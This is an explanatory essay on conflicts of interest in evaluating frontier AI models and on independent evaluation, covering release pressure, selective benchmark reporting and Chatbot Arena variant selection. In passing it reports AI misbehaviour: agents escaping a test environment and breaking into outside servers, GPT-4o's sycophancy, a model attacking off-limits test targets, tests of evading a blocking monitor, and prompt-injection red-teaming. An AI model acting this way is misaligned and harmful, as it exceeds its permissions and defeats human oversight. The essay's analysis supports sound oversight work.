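# Conflicts of interest in evaluating frontier AI models, and the case for independent academic evaluation

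## What is a conflict of interest in evaluating a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop them also run most of the tests on them, decide which results to publish, and gain or lose money depending on the results. That is a conflict of interest, and it is the main reason many researchers want non-profit groups, government institutes and universities to do more of the testing. An evaluation is independent when the developer does not control its questions, methods, conclusions or publication.

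The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is a typical case. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in the unreleased model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, but that new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and said the model would be available soon. The threshold came from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI judged the results against that rulebook and withheld the details until launch day, September 3, when it published them in its own document.

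None of this suggests that OpenAI misrepresented its results. It gave Astra a "critical" rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received, and says it delayed parts of the work to strengthen safeguards. The rating may also help OpenAI sell the model, since security firms can take it as a sign that Astra is the strongest hacking tool the company has built. The problem is only that a reader on September 1 had to take OpenAI's word for nearly all of this.

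### Terms

On launch day, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The cutoff for calling a model "frontier" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests.

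An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. OpenAI ran all three kinds on Astra. Experts tested what it could do by having it attack a hardened web browser. Staff tested what it tends to do by giving it nearly impossible hacking tasks, planting an off-limits target in the surrounding test software, and counting how often it attacked that target instead. Astra never did, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort. Staff tested what Astra could be made to do by having other models write prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful help.

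A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses. It belongs to SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the test and outperformed every human expert who had taken it.

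Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a test, through prompts, tools, further training or more computation. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting and with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Without such steps, evaluators can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. An older model, Opus 4, refused over 90% of the questions on one SecureBio test about dangerous pathogens, but it outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

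The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. On one set of SecureBio's tasks, every model used the same harness, which let it write Python, run shell commands and search databases of gene sequences. Whoever chooses the harness and decides how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well can change the final score considerably without altering any results.

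### A situation, not an accusation

Medicine had to define conflict of interest because drug makers pay for so much research on drugs. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. For an evaluator of AI models, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the model does. Secondary interests include revenue, launch dates, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are legitimate until they outweigh the primary interest. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more.

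A conflict of interest exists even if nobody acts on it. The National Academies call finding one "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional", but people still tend to take it as an insult.

An evaluator's record does not settle concerns about a conflict of interest, because outsiders can rarely infer motives from it, and a serious attempt to establish them would be slow and intrusive. Letting others check the results is not enough either. The National Academies argue that most people who depend on a result cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the harm is done. Checking is easier in AI than in medicine, since anyone with an account can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but outsiders still cannot check the results that matter most. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to exploit known software flaws, OpenAI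 was concerned about possible contamination (the benchmark material may have been in the model's training data) and built an internal version from 20 more recent flaws. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that test without its files, and before launch nobody outside could test Astra at all without its permission.

SecureBio withholds details of its tests that could help somebody make a weapon. It has to weigh openness against public safety, and an evaluator ought to care about both. The National Academies would call this a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest, because it doesn't involve private gain.

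Bias is an actual skew in a result, and it can occur even when no one has a stake in the outcome. OpenAI notes that models can gain points on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, by writing more, so on the professional version it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This correction lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and that of Astra, which writes shorter answers, from 68.2 to 64.7. The raw scores therefore overstated GPT-5.5's performance relative to Astra's by about two points.

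Fraud is reporting a result that you know to be false. A manager would commit fraud, for example, by watching a model fail a safety test and reporting that it passed. Incompetence is getting a result wrong through lack of skill or care. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures because the original runs were misconfigured. "Incompetence" is a harsh word for that mistake, but it belongs in this category because the figures were wrong and there is no sign that anyone lied.

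A reader who sees only the table in the system card cannot tell bias, fraud and honest mistakes apart. A conflict of interest makes bias more likely and creates a motive for fraud. It probably also slows the search for honest mistakes, at least those that make the product look good.

### Who evaluates, and on whose terms

Six kinds of evaluator do most of the work. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts differ.

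| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Contractor | The developer | The developer | The developer, or whatever the contract provides |
| Non-profit evaluator | Donors, sometimes the developer | The developer, before release | The evaluator, often after the developer has seen a draft |
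| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | The institute or its government |
| Commercial leaderboard | Customers, who may include developers | Nobody in particular: it uses ordinary accounts after release | The leaderboard |
| University group | Grants, sometimes credits from the developer | The developer, through ordinary accounts or research programmes | The researchers |

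Developers' own teams know the model best and have the most access to it. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, found that internal evaluation was more mature than external evaluation and a natural starting point for it. The agency also warned that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and quoted a comment that letting developers certify their own software "is a clear conflict of interest". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess the risks and outsiders, "where appropriate", confirm or supplement their work. The internal teams work under deadlines and hierarchies, and Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on safety staff to narrow a test's scope or sign off early.

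A contractor can say only what its contract allows, and the public seldom sees that contract. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts that can let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Developers often publish outside firms' results in their own reports. For example, OpenAI's system card includes results from Gray Swan, a security-testing firm that tried 1,810 attacks on Astra by hiding malicious instructions in material the model had to read. An attacker who got 15 tries at a scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor.

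Non-profits differ a lot in what funding they accept. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which companies pay. It refuses any funding that depends on the result. Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and too small to meet the need.

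Government institutes do not need a developer's money, and they can draw on classified information. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues weigh this access against the cost to the state. Nine countries and the European Union pool their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance for outside evaluators is the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The institutes depended on the developers' cooperation for this testing.

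Leaderboard scores mostly appear after a model launches. Artificial Analysis, a company, and Epoch AI, a research non-profit, run public benchmarks on released models, but *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* points out that their scores are not the ones people cite most. Academics often write a test that somebody else runs. ExploitGym, the source of those nearly impossible hacking tasks, is an academic benchmark, but OpenAI selected the hardest problems, added the off-limits targets and did the scoring. Some campaigners want a seventh kind of evaluator, private bodies licensed by the government to check AI systems.

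### Independence comes in parts

The table shows that an evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others, so "independent" works poorly as a yes-or-no label. An evaluator may choose the question, control the method, have money the developer cannot cut off, have secure access to the model, or be free to publish, and none of these guarantees another. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for evaluation reports, has separate entries for conflicts of interest, pay and incentives, and level of access.

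A university group with a public research grant may choose its own question, write its own tasks and publish without showing the developer a draft, but still reach the model through an account that the developer can close. If it loses that account, it can neither repeat the study nor test the next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on researchers who risk losing access, or facing legal threats, for probing models. Even if the developer does nothing, a group that hopes to study the next release has a reason to consider how the developer will react to its current paper.

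The problem with SecureBio's work on Astra was instead a lack of time. The group decides its own methods, writes its own reports and gives developers no power to redact unfavourable findings. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports, based on SecureBio's disclosure, that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, so the limited access also gave it less choice over which questions to study.

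An evaluator can depend on an AI company even if the company doesn't pay it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies. But it also said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

Adan and colleagues turn this into a method by separating authority over design (who decides what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, funding and model access). They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the grant period, but they count credits from a provider only in part. In a 2025 joint exercise between government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili,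 but there is no record that they ran a model; Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators with authority over design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result partly reflects the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing, so the cases are more useful as a record of who did what.

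### Testing a model and auditing a claim

Everything so far concerns tests on models. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, using evidence that is not public. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which establishes whether a particular claim is true, and they want auditors to do both. (Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, METR among them, and would have a stake in the growth of auditing.)

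The Astra card contains an example of a claim that testing cannot verify. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether the model tries to get round a second AI system that has just blocked one of its commands. Astra never did. OpenAI adds that its staff built this test after training had finished and did not use it in training. This matters because passing a test is weak evidence if the model was trained on it. An outsider with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, could test Astra for a year without learning whether OpenAI's statement about training is true. Dated files, training records and interviews with staff could probably settle the question in a week or so.

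Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust, and they place the best of current practice at the lowest level. The criteria also matter. An auditor who holds OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework can find out whether the company followed its own rules on Astra, but needs a standard that OpenAI did not write to judge whether those rules were strict enough.

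## What pressures act on evaluation teams inside AI companies?

An evaluation team inside an AI company tests a product that its colleagues built and its managers want to release. Its members often own shares in the company. Even if nobody lies, these pressures can affect the results. They can shorten a test, determine which version of the model is tested, raise the amount of evidence required to stop a launch over a concern, and limit who hears about that concern. Nearly all the documented cases come from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about how Google, Meta or Anthropic work.

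### Release dates

If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, citing eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers. According to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), these sources said that OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4, and that testers found concerning capabilities only after two months. A one-week test would presumably have missed them.

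Testers of o3, the next launch, expected to get less than a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes one person who blamed the short schedule on demand for the technology ("they want it out faster") and called the approach reckless. The sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version of a model than the one it released, or relied on an earlier model's results.

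Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI also pointed to automated tools and to tests on near-final models. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because automated tests are quick and testers who know what went wrong with the last model need less time on the next one. But automated tests only check for things that someone has already thought to test.

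The eight sources were anonymous. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relied on the Financial Times rather than on new sources, as did most of the other coverage. When Obsolete, a newsletter, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which doesn't show how many days the testers got.

Since then, outside testers have not regained the months they once had for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and SecureBio had only four working days with Astra. Access has improved in some ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outsiders early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, which lets them learn more in the short time they have.

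Some insiders still say that launches are rushed. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and published his reasons in the Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

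The launch date also matters less now, because models can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Freedman and Hadfield point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that one of the models involved was still in testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want outside tests during training. OpenAI has moved in this direction for its own safeguards. Its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) covers containment during research and monitoring of internal use as well as protections at release.

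### Scores that sell and scores that cost

Developers want high scores on public benchmarks. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter argues that they treat benchmarks as marketing tools, because a good result raises their valuation, which doesn't fall again when "obscure academics" question the result. He offers no data for this, but if he is right, developers lose very little by making a doubtful claim. He thinks academics face a similar temptation with their own systems.

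A developer has reason to want a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities. Most leading companies now have a frontier safety policy, which sets out how they will keep the risks of their best models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve and traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal. Under these policies, a high score on a hacking or biology test can oblige the company to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the launch. Safeguards take engineering time, and they annoy legitimate customers when they make the model refuse harmless requests.

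A team can act on either incentive without falsifying any scores. A team that wants to top a leaderboard will put more work into elicitation, while a team that has just got a low score on a bioweapons test has a reason not to try for a higher one. Testing an early, weaker version of the model, as the Financial Times' sources described, also tends to produce a low score.

The incentives to show high capability and low danger can conflict over a single skill. Hacking ability, for example, attracts security firms but can also trigger OpenAI's strictest safeguards. The best commercial outcome is probably a model that impresses buyers but stays just below the threshold for those safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had reached it. That kind of result deserves more weight than a record benchmark score or a reassuringly low danger score because, despite its value as advertising, reporting it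 went against the company's commercial interest.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company's model has a flaw that nobody has found yet. Fixing it would cost the company 20, and leaving it would cost users 50. If somebody traces the flaw to the company, the company would pay 100 in fines, repairs and lost business. The company would have to fix any flaw it found, so its only decision is whether to look.

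Suppose a company's model has a flaw that will cost users 50 unless it is fixed. If the company looks for the flaw, it will find it and have to pay 20 to fix it. If it doesn't look, it will lose 100 if the harm is traced to it. At a 10% chance of tracing, not looking costs the company 10 on average, so it prefers not to look, and users lose 50. If outside testing raises that chance to 50%, not looking costs the company 50 on average, so it looks.

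| Chance of tracing | Average cost of not looking | Cost of looking and fixing | What the company prefers | Loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | Not to look | 50 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | No preference | 0 or 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | To look | 0 |

In practice, the company doesn't know whether the flaw exists, and searching for it costs money. Suppose that a search costs 2 and that there is a 25% chance of a flaw. Searching then costs 7 on average (2 for the search, plus a quarter of 20), and not searching costs 25 multiplied by the chance of tracing. The company searches only if that chance is above 28%, compared with 20% before. It takes more outside pressure to make a company search for rarer flaws.

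The assumption about fixing matters a lot, because if the company could quietly leave a known flaw alone, knowing about it would do no harm and a cheap search would cost almost nothing. Knowing becomes a disadvantage when the penalty for concealment is higher than the penalty for ignorance. Suppose the company pays 300 if outsiders can show that it knew. At a 10% chance of tracing, keeping quiet about a known flaw has an expected cost of 30. A fix costs 20, so a company that finds the flaw will fix it, but a company that never looked still expects to lose only 10. Harsh penalties for concealment can therefore discourage testing, unless there is also a penalty for failing to test.

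The strongest reason to doubt the pessimistic version of this example is that companies need to know their products' faults. Suppose that users who suffer from the flaw leave, and that a fifth of their loss of 50 falls on the company. That adds 10 to the cost of silence, which then equals the cost of fixing the flaw even if the chance of tracing is only 10%. If the company's share is any larger, it will look for the flaw without outside pressure. We should therefore expect companies to search harder for faults that drive customers away than for faults that hurt people who aren't customers, such as a model giving help with a weapon or with an attack on somebody else's servers.

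### Careers and shares

An individual evaluator has similar incentives. If they delay a launch over a flaw that turns out to be harmless, everybody knows what the delay cost and who caused it. If they miss a real flaw, it may never come to light, and they share responsibility with the others who approved the launch. Evaluators who own company shares also profit from a successful launch, which adds to the pressure. The effect of owning shares on any particular result would be hard to document, because even the evaluator might not notice it.

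A team can also become less critical as staff who object leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that evaluation needed a neutral third party, and that as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees she would be more comfortable and effective outside. Her departure benefited METR but left OpenAI with one fewer internal critic.

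OpenAI's safety teams have not been secure places to build a career. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which summarises a Financial Times story of August 2026, reports that the company dissolved its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe risks, and moved its biology and cybersecurity work to other teams. OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, three teams concerned with longer-term risks. The head of the preparedness team stayed to work on the risks of self-improving AI, and moving work to other teams doesn't necessarily reduce it. But no central team now assesses models for severe risks, and the remaining evaluators know that earlier safety teams were dissolved.

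Some employees have spoken out despite fears for their careers. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, as saying that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. But signing a petition with more than a thousand other people is safer than being the only person holding up a launch.

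### Review before publication

Managers, lawyers and communications staff usually have to approve an unwelcome finding before the public sees it, and each can have a good reason to change it. A manager may want another run to confirm the result, a lawyer may worry about a sentence that a plaintiff could quote, and communications staff may think a technical caveat will confuse people. Their edits will tend to make the report more reassuring, because a frightening report causes trouble immediately, while an overly reassuring one may never cause any.

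There is little public evidence of how often this happens, since companies rarely release their drafts. Some evidence comes from a pilot in which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, assess its safety systems from the inside. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. OpenAI may have been protecting trade secrets, but outside readers cannot tell.

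Secrecy also limits what staff know about each other's work. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures there were "very siloed", and described never being able to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises. An evaluator in that position may not realise that a colleague has found the same problem.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

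OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic model despite some testers' concerns. The automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some of the expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, said it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

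The favourable A/B test results were weaker evidence of the update's quality than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests drew on the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them whether or not its answers were good.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. That is fair, but easier to see in hindsight. The testers had a vague unease, and a company that cancelled every update somebody found slightly off would release very little. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or lost revenue, so there is no evidence that anyone knowingly put money ahead of a safety finding. The case does show that the burden of proof fell on the testers who had doubts, since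 good metrics were enough to launch the update despite their expert impressions.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

### The dismissals of October 2026

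OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them say the company objected to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had campaigned for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people follow what a model is trying to do. On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some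 of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. The staff suspected Greenblatt of the leak, which he denies.

METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the attack, and Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised their conversations. But OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work. Its spokeswoman said that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

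The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* that he was told he had been "speaking too much to third-party safety organizations". Wang says the company's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, yet its spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem. OpenAI had given Wang that access for recruiting. She says she had asked the company to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

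In its fullest reply, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers published, but doesn't describe the breach. OpenAI also says it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

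Some evidence supports OpenAI's side. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, Balesni had posted on September 10 that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both kept their jobs for another three weeks, so public criticism alone probably wasn't the reason they were fired. Companies also have ordinary reasons to guard model designs, and Anthropic doesn't allow its staff to share them with METR. None of this rules out the narrower complaint that OpenAI punished staff for working too closely with outsiders.

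OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The dispute can affect evaluation teams even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also deny it, so the denial gives the remaining staff little reassurance. Employees who are unsure what they can tell auditors will be cautious, and an evaluator may decide not to answer even a permitted question. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the clear written rules he requests on contact with auditors would help whichever side is right.

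### When internal findings prevail

Commercial pressure does not always override internal test results. The best evidence is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship, because of its own tests. The Straits Times reports that the company judged the model unreliable and found that it frequently ignored instructions.

Several circumstances favored the finding, however. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions, so safety and commercial interests were aligned. OpenAI also had another model to offer, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched on September 29 at a fifth of Astra's price. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident would have been very damaging.

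That attack had already changed the company's behaviour. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). These were real sacrifices, but the company made them after outsiders had learned of the attack.

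Anthropic's behaviour that summer also fits the worked example. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield note that nobody had detected the break-ins at the time, and argue that the public learned of these failures only because the companies chose to report them. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for outside verification bodies. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but it could presumably have looked earlier and didn't until another company's scandal gave it a reason to.

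Internal findings seem to prevail most easily when they include a number, when an existing rule specifies what that number should trigger, and when customers or outsiders would notice the fault anyway. The GPT-4o testers had neither a number nor a rule to support their unease, but OpenAI acted within days once users could see the problem. These cases are a skewed sample because they exclude any findings that companies successfully buried.

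A company can easily miss a weak test for a rare danger. If a team makes only a brief attempt to get dangerous biological information out of a model, it will record a low score, which looks like good news. No customer will complain, and the score will not reach a threshold that would require anyone to look again.

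## How can a score mislead when every number is true?

A developer can mislead readers without changing any results. It chooses which benchmarks to show, which version of its model to submit, how much help and computation the model gets, and which rivals to compare it with. It can also train the model for the type of task a benchmark contains. Any of these choices can raise a published score, and most can have an innocent explanation.

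The simplest method is selective reporting, which means looking at the results and then choosing only some to publish. Suppose two companies' models are equally good overall, and each beats the other on 10 of 20 benchmarks. Either company can publish only the 10 that its model won. Anyone who repeated those tests would get the same scores, so readers could discover the problem only by finding out about the other 10.

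### Which benchmarks to show

Developers often report different benchmarks from their competitors. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected by hand every benchmark that 11 developers named when they announced new models in 2025. The sample covers 139 releases from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and includes 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most common and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, while the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. A buyer choosing between two companies' models may therefore find few scores to compare.

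Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators say it tests coding, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or work by AI agents, and xAI switched its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This makes it harder to judge construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

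Some developers also write the tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, 10 of them by OpenAI. Errors in a benchmark don't seem to stop companies from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that benchmark's mentions in the sample came after the report.

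None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety. Companies usually put safety results in system cards, which the researchers left out because they were studying advertising.

Baack and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their data fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because they cover only published results and can't show whether a company left out a bad one. Some of the variety in benchmarks also arises because video and coding models need different tests, and because a benchmark stops being useful once every model gets nearly full marks. (The paper discloses that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, part of one of the companies in the sample.) To prove selective reporting, researchers would need to find tests that a company ran but didn't publish, and they have found some for one leaderboard.

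### Which variant to submit

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength. It assumes that the probability of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests.

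*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, or "battles", between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the data came from the leaderboard's public releases, which exclude private tests, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. Some of the models there had code names. The researchers asked these models who had made them, and assigned a model to a company if it named that company consistently.

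"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. University labs had none. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result. The count is rough because it relied on asking models who made them, and they sometimes answer incorrectly. The period also included Meta's launch, so Meta may look more unusual than it was. But LMArena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, did not dispute the count in its published reply.

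### The arithmetic of picking the best

Testing many variants and picking the best can raise a company's score even if none of them is better than the others. Every score contains some error, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is about 46%. On average, the highest score is 20 points above the variant's true level. Picking the best of two adds about 6 points, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 50 about 22, so the first few variants account for most of the gain.

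An error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. The standard deviation of the error would be about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals of known strength, and about 6 points after 3,000.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the developer Cohere. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is noise. A company that could discard the lower score would gain several places from that noise.

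In practice, variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. The table keeps the error at 10 points and varies how much the 27 variants truly differ, again assuming normal distributions.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's expected score, above the average variant | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
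| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

As the variants become more different, the company gains more by testing them all, but luck explains less of the result. We therefore can't tell how inflated Meta's best score was just from the fact that it tested 27 variants. We also don't know whether Meta chose its final model by this score. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is bigger than chance would usually produce, so one version probably was better at pleasing Arena's voters.

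Luck also affects a score less as people keep voting. If a winner's score starts 20 points too high, doubling the total number of votes should cut the expected error to about 10 points, and increasing the total tenfold should cut it to about 2. But by then the company has already announced its launch-day rank.

### Unequal exposure

The number of battles a model takes part in matters because its developer can learn from them what Arena's users ask. A company that connects its own model to the site receives every question sent to that model, while providers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

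Singh and colleagues found large differences in how often companies' models appeared in battles. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The maximum was 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

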